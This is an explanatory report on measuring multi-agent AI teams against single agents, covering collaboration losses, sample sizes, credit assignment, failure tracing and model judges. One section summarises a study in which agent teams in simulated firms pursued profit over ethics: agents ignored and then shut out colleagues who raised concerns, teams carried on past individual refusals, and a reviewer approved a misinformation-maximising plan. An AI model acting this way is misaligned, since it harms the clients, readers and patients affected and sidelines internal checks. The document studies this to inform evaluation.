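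Larger models and those that reason before answering tended to do better in pairs, which suggests that the gap may narrow as models improve. But capability wasn't enough, since Grok 3 did worse in pairs than the smaller Grok 3 mini. Speaking order also mattered. OpenAI's o3 and the weaker GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.77 together when o3 spoke first and 0.62 when GPT-4.1 mini did. As the first speaker, o3 proposed a coordinate system and asked for the missing squares, but when it spoke second, it partly copied its partner's less careful style.

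Scores rose substantially even when o3 wrote only the opening message and weaker agents did the rest. The weaker agents could evidently cooperate much better than they did by default. Davidson and colleagues call for training in collaboration, but this improvement didn't require such training.

Training can't fix a loss that would affect even perfect reasoners. Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, give an example with two agents, Alice and Bob, and three coin tosses, b₁, b₂ and b₃, each equal to 1 or −1. Alice sees the first and third, and Bob sees the second. The probability that the right action is "yes" is

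0.5 + 0.20b₁ + 0.15b₁b₂ + 0.10b₁b₂b₃.

Suppose Alice and Bob take turns and can say only which action they prefer. Alice starts by following b₁. Bob's toss is never strong enough to change that preference, so he repeats it, and Alice learns nothing about b₂. If they state probabilities instead, Bob can work out b₁ from Alice's probability and Alice can work out b₂ from Bob's, so the third message uses all the information. The two methods lead to different decisions in a quarter of cases, but in those cases the evidence only slightly favors one action. Accuracy is therefore only a little higher when they state probabilities (72.5%) than when they state actions (70%).

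When Shi and colleagues had language models state probabilities in the maze task, the models often did no better than when they named a move, because the probabilities were unreliable. Correcting the probabilities to match how often the models were right improved results for every model tested. The loss in the coin example would affect any model, but developers can remove it by changing what the agents send.

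### Smaller gains from better models

*Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems?* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence for the second view. It compares published results for three teams built on an early ChatGPT model with results from the same tests repeated on Gemini 2.0 Flash. The last two columns show the share of the single agent's errors that each team removed, calculated from the scores.

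| Team and test | ChatGPT, alone and in a team | Gemini, alone and in a team | Errors removed, ChatGPT | Errors removed, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT, coding exercises (HumanEval) | 67.0%, 87.7% | 90.2%, 93.2% | 63% | 31% |
| Self-collaboration, coding exercises (MBPP) | 52.2%, 68.2% | 79.6%, 80.8% | 33% | 6% |
| Debate, grade-school maths (GSM8K) | 77%, 85% | 93.8%, 94.6% | 35% | 13% |

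Some decline in the gain from using a team is inevitable, because a team can't add 20 points to a score of 90%. But the teams also removed a smaller share of the remaining errors, so the limited room for improvement only partly explains the decline. On the maths test, the team scored 0.8 points higher than the single agent but used about 13 times as many output tokens.

Another result in the paper fits the trend less well. When the researchers moved from Gemini 1.5 Flash to Gemini 2.0 Flash, the share of questions that only the team got right stayed about the same, and so did the share that only the single agent got right. The team's lead is the first share minus the second, which implies that it stayed about the same too. The clearest evidence of a decline in the lead therefore comes from comparing the researchers' own runs with older published ones.

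Fixed tests also exaggerate how quickly teams become less useful as models improve, because people give better models harder work. Teams still consistently beat single agents on AIME, the hardest maths test in the study, though they used 11 times as many output tokens. The Navier–Stokes proof is a more extreme case. The 45% threshold proposed by Kim and colleagues has a similar weakness, because a model that is above it on today's tasks may be well below it on the tasks people try next.

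Tests with current models show that upgrading the models doesn't reliably close the gap between a team and a single agent. The table gives results from the clinic scenarios that Paliskara and colleagues ran. It shows how often urgent patients got timely appointments and displaced patients got new ones when the relevant facts came from several callers.

| Model | One coordinator | Team with messages | Gap in points |
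|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 59.6% | 44.8% | 14.8 |
| Opus 5 | 84.6% | 70.2% | 14.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 70.2% | 44.9% | 25.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.6% | 56.9% | 35.7 |

Within each company, the stronger model improved both the team and the coordinator, but the gap between them stayed almost the same for Anthropic's models and grew by ten points for OpenAI's. The way the facts were divided mattered a great deal. When each patient gave all the facts in one call, Sol's team reached 92.8%, only four points behind its coordinator. This supports the view that some losses come from the team's structure, but they could be fixed, since better instructions lifted the Claude teams above their coordinators.

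### Simulated firms that do more and behave worse

A team can score better than a single agent and still do worse in another way. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, compared teams with single agents on 12 business tasks. In ten, a simulated consultancy wrote a proposal for a client, such as a bank that wanted more profit from loans. The researchers based these ten tasks on cases in which US agencies had penalised companies. In the other two, a software team built a program to recommend news articles or to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

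Each task had a business score and an ethics score, both from 0 to 1. For the proposals, a language model graded business value and how well the plan followed the published principles that Anthropic uses to train Claude. For the news program, the scores measured views and the share of misinformation among the recommended articles. For the sepsis program, they measured cost and missed cases. The table shows the team's average score minus the single agent's.

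| Setting | Business, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +0.55 | −0.48 | +0.06 | −0.05 |
| News | +0.09 | −0.14 | +0.10 | −0.14 |
| Sepsis | +0.16 | −0.15 | +0.01 | −0.01 |

With Opus 4.1, teams did better than single agents for the business and worse on ethics in all three settings. Single agents refused more of the consultancy requests, and a refusal earned a perfect ethics score, but this accounted for only about 22% of the ethics gap. Among proposals that addressed the request, the gap was still 1.59 standard deviations. People who rated 74 proposals without knowing which came from teams also judged the teams' proposals less ethical, at 0.38 compared with 0.72 for single agents. That gap was 0.87 standard deviations, half the size of the gap in the grading model's scores for the same proposals.

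The design of the tasks causes part of the trade-off. For example, fake news stories attracted more views, and treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one. A system that pursues the business goal more effectively will therefore tend to score worse on ethics unless something constrains it. Teams also explore more options than single agents. Suppose 20% of possible plans are harmful and these are also the most profitable. An agent that considers two plans has a 36% chance of finding a harmful one, while a team that considers ten has an 89% chance. If the team picks the most profitable plan and nobody is assigned to reject harmful ones, it will usually choose a harmful plan.

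Dividing the work can also remove the restraint. Agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, contributed without considering the ethics of the whole plan. When other agents raised concerns, their colleagues ignored them and then stopped emailing them. Refusals are much less effective when the remaining agents can carry on. If each agent would independently refuse a request half the time, a team of five that continues with whoever is willing would stop only when all five refuse, which is about 3% of the time, compared with 50% for a single agent.

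Reviewers didn't reliably help. In one run of the news task, an agent proposed a strategy that maximised misinformation, and another agent approved it despite having written a more balanced algorithm.

The gap depended more on the model than on how the researchers organised the team. It changed little across 90 consultancies that differed in size, roles and lines of communication. GPT-4.1 showed no clear gap because its single agents also scored low on ethics. GPT-5 mini's teams often did worse for the business because agents failed to send emails in the right format.

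Opus 4.5 nearly closed the ethics gap between single agents and teams in the consultancy and sepsis settings, which supports the view that better models can remove such losses. In the news setting, it made both more cautious by the same amount, so the gap remained. In the consultancies, teams built on Opus 4.5 scored about 0.50 higher on ethics than teams built on Opus 4.1, but 0.58 lower on business value.

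## How to measure a team

Developers have to run a team with and without an agent to learn whether it helps, because they can't tell from the agent's own score. The comparison can still mislead them if, for instance, one team wins only because it used more computing, or because the test was too short to separate skill from luck.

### Setting up a fair comparison

Developers should choose the test tasks before they build the team, and the tasks should resemble the work the team will do. *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (Jang and Kim, 2026) examines programs that automatically design a team from a set of practice questions. One team designed on true-or-false questions answered 72.5% of new true-or-false questions correctly, but only 0.6% of multiple-choice questions about law. In one example of this kind of failure, an agent answered "True" to a question with lettered options.

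Developers also need to pick the best member using different tasks from those used to compare it with the team. Suppose four agents are each right 70% of the time, with independent errors, and a developer tests them on 100 tasks. The highest of the four scores will average about 74.7%, because the agent with the top score is usually one that got lucky. A team with a true accuracy of 73% would then seem worse than its best member, although it is more accurate than all four. Scoring the chosen agent on new tasks removes this inflation. Similarly, a developer who tries ten team designs and keeps the one with the highest score needs new tasks to measure how good it is.

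A single agent should get the same budget as the team it is compared with, but the budget could be measured in tokens, money or time. Suppose four agents work in parallel and each uses 10,000 tokens in two minutes. Working at the same speed, a single agent would need eight minutes to use the team's 40,000 tokens, and could use only 10,000 in two minutes. If the agents run on different models, the same number of tokens may also cost different amounts. Testing both the team and the single agent at several budgets is safest, because the team may do better at one budget and worse at another.

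Comparing a team with simpler arrangements helps to show why it performs poorly. Besides coordinators and silent teams, Paliskara and colleagues tested solo agents in two of their four environments, giving one user's agent the shared resource to itself. A low solo score would mean the task is too hard for the agent even without competition. If a silent team does as well as one that exchanges messages, the messages aren't helping.

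Team size and the members' capability should vary separately. Suppose a developer gets these scores:

| | Three agents | Five agents |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 60% | 66% |
| Stronger model | 75% | 70% |

Moving from three weaker agents to five stronger ones raises the score by 10 points. A developer who tested only those two teams might think both changes helped, but adding two agents lowers the stronger team's score by 5 points. In at least one version of the test, the extra agents should also run on the same model as the others, because otherwise the larger team differs in its mix of models as well as its size.

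### How many tasks and how many runs

The team and the baseline should attempt the same tasks, because only the tasks where one succeeds and the other fails show which is better. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends analysing the differences in score question by question, and working out beforehand whether the test has enough questions to detect a difference of the size that matters.

Let b be the share of tasks that only the team gets right and c the share that only the baseline gets right. The team's lead is d = b − c. If each task counts as +1, −1 or 0, the variance of the result is (b + c) − d², and the number of tasks needed is

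n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × ((b + c) − d²) / d².

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning that it will detect a real lead of size d four times out of five. Suppose the team and the baseline disagree on 15% of tasks and the team is 3 points better, so that b is 9% and c is 6%. Then

n = 7.84 × (0.15 − 0.0009) / 0.0009 ≈ 1,300.

| Difference to detect | Tasks needed, 15% disagreement | Tasks needed, 30% disagreement |
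|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 110 | 230 |
| 5 points | 460 | 930 |
| 3 points | 1,300 | 2,600 |
| 1 point | 11,800 | 23,500 |

If the team and the baseline attempted different tasks and scored 83% and 80%, each would need about 2,600 tasks to detect the same 3-point difference. Many published tests of teams are far smaller. For example, Pappu and colleagues used 100 questions from each benchmark. If the team and the baseline both answer the same 100 questions, and exactly one of them is right on 15% of those questions, the test can reliably detect only differences of about 10 points or more.

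Repeated runs matter because an agent may solve a task on one try and fail on the next, but they can't replace additional tasks. Suppose a developer runs 100 tasks ten times each, and the team's lead on one run of a task has a correlation of 0.5 with its lead on another run of that task. The formula for effective team size applies here too, and the 1,000 runs are worth only

1,000 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 180

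independent tasks. Paliskara and colleagues usually ran each arrangement 20 times per scenario, but their margins of error apply only to the scenarios they tested. Their merge queue had three scenarios, so even precise results there say little about how teams would do in a fourth.

Researchers often ignore this kind of dependence. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors in typical evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. If so, a margin reported as ±2 points should be between ±3.3 and ±5. *evalci* (2026) reanalysed a public comparison of several models and found that a third of the gaps between adjacent models in the ranking weren't statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

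*A Calibrated Instrument* also describes checking the procedure by comparing two samples from the same model, where any difference must be noise. Developers can do the same with a team by comparing two sets of runs with nothing changed between them. If the second set scores 4 points higher than the first, a 3-point gain after adding an agent isn't convincing.

Failing to find harm from a new agent does not show that it is harmless. If the team scores 1 point lower with the agent on 100 tasks, and the two versions disagree on 15% of them, the margin of error is about ±8 points, so the true effect could be anywhere from a 9-point loss to a 7-point gain. The developers should decide before the test how large a loss they would accept, such as 2 points, and add the agent only if the range excludes any larger loss.

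### Why removing one agent can mislead

The natural test of a member's value, removing it to see whether the score falls, can give the wrong answer. One example is the team with one 90% agent (A) and two 70% agents (B and C). It is right on 86.8% of true-or-false questions, less than A's 90%, because B and C sometimes outvote A. This example assumes that the agents' errors are independent and that the team breaks ties at random.

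| Agents on the team | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (a guess) | 50% |
| B or C alone | 70% |
| B and C | 70% |
| A alone | 90% |
| A and B, or A and C | 80% |
| A, B and C | 86.8% |

Removing either B or C lowers accuracy from 86.8% to 80%, but removing both raises it to 90%. Each weaker agent is useful mainly because the other is there, although removing only one makes it seem to contribute 6.8 points. When A is paired with just B or C, a coin toss settles their disagreements, so A loses half of them. Adding the other weaker agent recovers some of the lost accuracy, because it usually sides with A when A is right.

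A more thorough way to assign credit is the Shapley value, which Shapley proposed in 1953. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls it the canonical starting point for dividing credit. It is the average change in the team's score when an agent joins, over every order in which the agents could arrive. If v(S) is the score of a sub-team S and the full team has n agents, agent i's Shapley value is

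φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S + i) − v(S)],

where the sum covers every sub-team S that doesn't include i. Three agents can arrive in six orders. For B, they give:

| Already on the team | Number of orders | Change when B joins |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 2 | +0.200 |
| A | 1 | −0.100 |
| C | 1 | 0 |
| A and C | 2 | +0.068 |

B's Shapley value is therefore

(2 × 0.200 − 0.100 + 0 + 2 × 0.068) / 6 = +0.073.

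C's value is the same and A's is +0.223. The three values add up to 0.368, the team's lead over guessing. Both weaker agents have positive values, even though the team would do better without them. Much of their credit comes from the orders in which they arrive first and are compared only with a coin toss, a situation no developer with access to A would face.

The values also depend on the score assigned to a team with no agents. If that score were 0 instead of 50%, because an empty team gives no answer, B's value would rise to +0.239 even though no agent performed differently.

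*Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) treats a negative Shapley value as a sign that an agent reduces the team's performance. The example shows that a positive value doesn't mean the team needs the agent. The Shapley value is better suited to dividing a reward among agents that have already worked together. *Shapley-Coop* (2025), for example, uses it to set payments that encourage self-interested agents to cooperate.

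Exact Shapley values require a score for every sub-team, so researchers often use a shortcut. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) masks one agent's part in a recorded run and measures how the result changes. In the example, removing one agent at a time would credit B and C with 6.8 points each and never test A alone.

To decide which agents belong on a team, developers have to test its sub-teams. Three agents form seven possible teams, five form 31 and ten form 1,023. If the agents answer separately and then vote, developers can score every sub-team from one set of stored answers. If the agents talk or share files, each sub-team needs new runs, which *Semantic Cooperative Games* warns can be expensive and unstable. Developers who can't test every sub-team should at least test each agent alone, the full team with each agent removed in turn, and the full team without whole groups of weaker or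 similar agents.

### Measuring how the agents work

Final scores don't show why a team did well or badly. Process measures describe what happened during the work, but each has blind spots.

| Measure | Definition | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Unique correct contributions | Tasks or parts that only this agent gets right | Whether the team used them |
| Participation | Share of agents that take at least one action | Whether the actions helped, or whether an idle agent was right to stand aside |
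| Duplicated work | Share of subtasks that more than one agent does | Whether the second attempt was a deliberate check |
| Overwritten work | Share of edits that another agent later replaces | Damage without overwriting, as when a new cache returns old prices |
| Messages per turn | Messages sent, divided by turns taken | Whether the recipients read them in time |
| Cost per success | Total cost, including failed runs, divided by successes | What the extra successes cost |

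The first measure can be misleading. In the earlier vote on ten questions, agent D had a unique correct answer and agent C had none, but the team did better with C.

Cost per success can make a team look like better value than it is. Suppose one agent solves 60 of 100 tasks for $30 in total, and a team solves 70 of them for $140. The cost per success is $0.50 for the agent and $2 for the team, but the team's ten extra successes cost an additional $110, or $11 each.

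Changing one condition at a time can reveal more than a process measure. Pappu and colleagues split a team's shortfall into two parts. The identification gap is how much the team improves when it is told who its expert is, and the leveraging gap is how far it still falls short of that expert. In their moon survival task, the identification gap was about zero and the leveraging gap was 10.4 places, so better ways of finding the expert would not have helped these teams.

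### Good scores and poor teamwork

A team can get the right answer even when its members hardly work together. So and colleagues call this "illusory coordination" and propose two ways to measure it. Role alignment rewards an agent whose output resembles its role description and differs from its teammates' outputs:

(similarity to its role) × (1 − average similarity to teammates' outputs).

If an agent's output has a similarity of 0.6 to its role and 0.3 to its teammates' outputs, its role alignment is 0.42. If all the agents write nearly the same thing, so that the similarity to teammates' outputs rises to 0.9, the agent's role alignment falls to 0.06.

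Connection significance measures whether agents use one another's messages. A language model labels each incoming message as useful (+1) or unhelpful (−1). The label gets more weight if the agent's output closely resembles that message, relative to how closely it resembles the question, the agent's role and the other messages. A negative total means unhelpful messages influenced the agent more than useful ones.

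So and colleagues applied both measures to teams of GPT-OSS-20B agents. A team designed on legal questions scored 41.8% on university science problems, better than the 38.9% scored by a team designed on science. But the first team's role alignment on the science problems was only 22% of its level on legal questions, and its connection significance was negative. Across six benchmarks, neither measure's correlation with accuracy exceeded about 0.12 in either direction. When a larger model labelled 100 records of these teams' work using MAST, 59% of the failures involved roles or connections, including repeated steps.

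The low scores don't prove that the teams worked badly. An agent whose role is to extract legal text should ignore that role when the question is about physics, and agents that agree on a correct answer will write similar things. Another result suggests that the role measure may miss what makes a role useful. When So and colleagues gave a team roles designed for a different subject, accuracy fell by 13.0 points on average, so roles mattered. Using connections designed for a different subject lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points on average, but by 5.4 points on questions that require facts from several long documents.

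Developers can test coordination more directly by blocking the agents' messages, or replacing them with messages from an unrelated task, and seeing whether accuracy falls. If it doesn't, the agents' individual ability explains the score.

### Several users and unfamiliar partners

When agents act for different people, developers should report the group's value as a share of the best possible value, the worst-off user's result, and Jain's index, which measures how evenly results are spread across users.

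The best plan for the group may be uneven, so Paliskara and colleagues also calculated that plan's Jain index for comparison. Suppose a shared budget can fully cover only three of four users' jobs. The best plan gives three users 100% and the fourth nothing, for an index of 0.75. A team that finishes 30% of each user's work has a perfect index of 1, even though three of the four users are much worse off. The index is also undefined when nobody gets anything, so the researchers had to exclude those runs. Excluding the worst runs can make the average index look better.

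The worst-off user's result depends on whether you average across runs before or after finding the lowest result. If a team runs nightly and its four users take turns getting nothing while the other three get everything, each user averages 75% over time, but the lowest result every night is zero. A report should give both the lowest long-run average and the average of each run's lowest result.

An agent that will meet other people's agents also needs tests with unfamiliar partners. Copies of one model may share habits, such as how they write coordinates, that a different model lacks. Developers should test each pair in both speaking orders, since the order changed the scores in the maze tests by Davidson and colleagues. Five agents therefore need 20 pairings. Developers should also hold back some partners during design, as they do some tasks, and report the worst partnership as well as the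 average. An agent that scores 90 with its own copy and 60 with strangers may be a worse choice for a public service than one that scores 80 and 75.

### Tracing a failure to one agent

After a failure, developers want to know which agent to fix. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a test of methods for identifying that agent, with 184 failed runs from 127 systems. Each method must find the decisive error, which is the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed, and the agent responsible for it. The best methods named the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step 14.2%. Naming the agent is easier because, as *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) notes, a method can pick the wrong step and still name the right agent.

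Later methods do much better. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) maps which steps use information from earlier ones, then follows suspicious steps back to their sources and forward to their effects. In one run, an agent had to count the films that appeared in two top-ten lists. Another agent had retrieved a table with *Demon Slayer* in tenth place, but the counting agent skipped that film and found five instead of six. The method correctly traced the error to the comparison of the two lists, even though the error became visible only in the final answer.

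Two newer tests address weaknesses in Who&When. *Who&When Pro* replays the start of a successful run and then inserts an error, so the cause of the failure is known. According to *ReCast* (2026), *Who&When Pro* keeps only the errors that turn success into failure. TraceElephant, built from 220 failures, records what each agent read as well as what it wrote (Chen, Wang and colleagues, *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, 2026). The ranges in the table cover three models.

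| Test | Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | Best methods in 2025 | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Who&When | One reading of the whole record by newer models | 62.0–62.5% | 14.7–17.9% |
| Who&When | Deng and colleagues | 68.5–72.3% | 48.9–52.7% |
| Who&When Pro, text runs | One reading of the whole record by newer models | 67.4–71.9% | 68.3–71.7% |
| Who&When Pro, text runs | Deng and colleagues | 75.3–85.4% | 76.3–80.3% |
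| TraceElephant | An agent that searches the record | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| TraceElephant | The same, with parts of the run repeated | 66.7% | 33.3% |

The step figures for Who&When Pro are high mainly because its errors are easier to find. The same models, reading the whole record once, found the right step about 70% of the time on Who&When Pro and about 16% on Who&When. (Agent accuracy can be lower than step accuracy on Who&When Pro because agent accuracy covers only the 89 runs with several agents, while step accuracy covers all 300.) Results also vary within Who&When, where *FALAT* (2026) found the right step in 46.0% of runs by automatically designed teams but only 29.1% of runs by human-designed teams.

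An incomplete record makes failures much harder to trace. When Chen and colleagues hid the agents' inputs and the description of the system, accuracy at identifying the responsible agent fell from 66% to 54%, and accuracy at identifying the step where the failure occurred fell from 30% to 17%. Developers who expect to investigate failures should therefore log each agent's instructions and everything it read. All of these TraceElephant figures come from tests in which the method was given the task's correct answer. Without that answer, the agent that searched the record found the right step 26.1% of the time.

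The tests also differ in how they define responsibility for a failure. Suppose one agent invents a fact and a fact-checking agent lets it through. Under the Who&When definition, the first agent made the decisive error. Chen and colleagues blame the checker, because the team could have recovered until the check failed. Even under one definition, expert annotators didn't always agree. On TraceElephant, their initial agreement was 0.72 on which agent was responsible and 0.64 on which step, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

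Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, tested how well judge models identify the step where a run went wrong. Four judges had each labeled one step as the first mistake in each of 47 failed runs by single coding agents. The researchers restarted the agent from many points in each run and measured how often it succeeded. If the agent succeeds 60% of the time when restarted just before a step and 20% just after, that step lowered its chance of success by 40 percentage points. At 66% of the labeled steps, the chance of success didn't drop at all, and the judges picked the step where it fell most in only 7 of 188 answers. The two newest judges, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, also reported mistakes in 8 of 10 successful runs, though some of these may have been real mistakes from which the agent recovered.

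This test can also miss mistakes that an agent makes nearly every time. If an agent almost always misreads a certain file, its chance of success is already low before it opens the file and hardly changes afterwards. The misreading is still worth fixing, but the test identifies only where a run went worse than usual for that agent. It also requires many restarts, an average of 331 per failed run.

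Identifying the kind of failure is difficult too. In *Know the Shape, Find the Fault*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had models label records with MAST's 14 failure modes. GPT-5.4's F1 score, which falls with both missed failures and false alarms, averaged 0.37 across the modes. Telling the models how the agents were connected raised GPT-5.4's score only to 0.40, but raised a smaller model's from 0.17 to 0.35.

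Imperfect diagnoses can still be useful. When Deng and colleagues fed theirs into a program that writes lessons for future tasks, accuracy on later tasks was 6 to 15 points higher than with the program's usual method. But in tests by Shen and colleagues, restarting a run at the step a judge had blamed slightly lowered the expected success rate. Before removing or retraining an agent, developers should correct the suspected step, run the rest of the task several times, and see whether the team succeeds.

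### When models grade the team

Many tasks, such as writing a report, have no answer key, so developers often ask a language model to grade the results. An unreliable judge adds noise to the scores, but one that favours a certain style can score the worse system higher. Suppose a judge passes 90% of right answers from both a single agent and a team, but passes 20% of the agent's wrong answers and 30% of the team's, because the team presents them more convincingly. An agent that is right 80% of the time would score 76.0%, and a team that is right 78% of the time would score 76.8%.

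Adding more judges helps little if they share preferences. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* tested nine models from seven developers as judges on three sets of questions about how sentences relate and on RewardBench, where judges pick the better of two responses. On the first question set, the judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so nine judges were worth 2.18 independent votes, compared with 1.96 for five judges.

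| Test | Majority of nine judges | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 95.5% |

The best judge's scores are somewhat inflated because it was chosen using the same questions. With 1,000 questions per test, this could add at most about two points if the judges were equally good, far less than the gap on SNLI. A developer would also need correct answers to find the best judge.

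For six of the nine judges, removing just that judge raised the panel's accuracy on MNLI. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro raised accuracy by 1.3 points. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Asking them to reason step by step made their errors more alike and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

On the three sentence tests, "wrong" means disagreeing with the majority of 100 people, and some of the questions are ambiguous. But ambiguity doesn't fully explain why the nine judges were worth so few votes. They were worth only 2.67 votes on questions where at least 80% of the people agreed, and 1.99 on RewardBench, which has fixed correct answers. By the paper's estimate, panels of people were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes. The comparison is only rough, because that estimate came from simulated panels of ten that treated all the people as interchangeable.

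A sample graded by people is more useful than several extra model judges. It should include work from both the team and the baseline, and the graders shouldn't know which is which. Developers can then measure how often the model judge passes wrong answers from each.

### A reporting checklist

A report on whether an added or upgraded agent helps should give:

- the source and number of the tasks, and whether anyone used them to design the team
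- whether the change added, replaced or copied an agent
- the scores of the old team, the best member chosen on separate tasks, and one agent with the team's budget
- the tokens, money and time that each arrangement used
- separate results for changes in team size and in the members' capability
- the number of runs per task, how many tasks each side alone got right, and a margin of error that treats runs of one task as related
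- the scores of each agent alone, the team without each agent, and the team without groups of agents
- the process measures, and what happened when the developers blocked messages or changed roles
- the group's total value, the worst-off user's result and Jain's index, if the agents serve different people
- results with unfamiliar partners, if the agent will meet any
- how the developers traced failures, and whether correcting the suspected step led to success
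- how often any model judge agreed with human graders, separately for the team and the baseline
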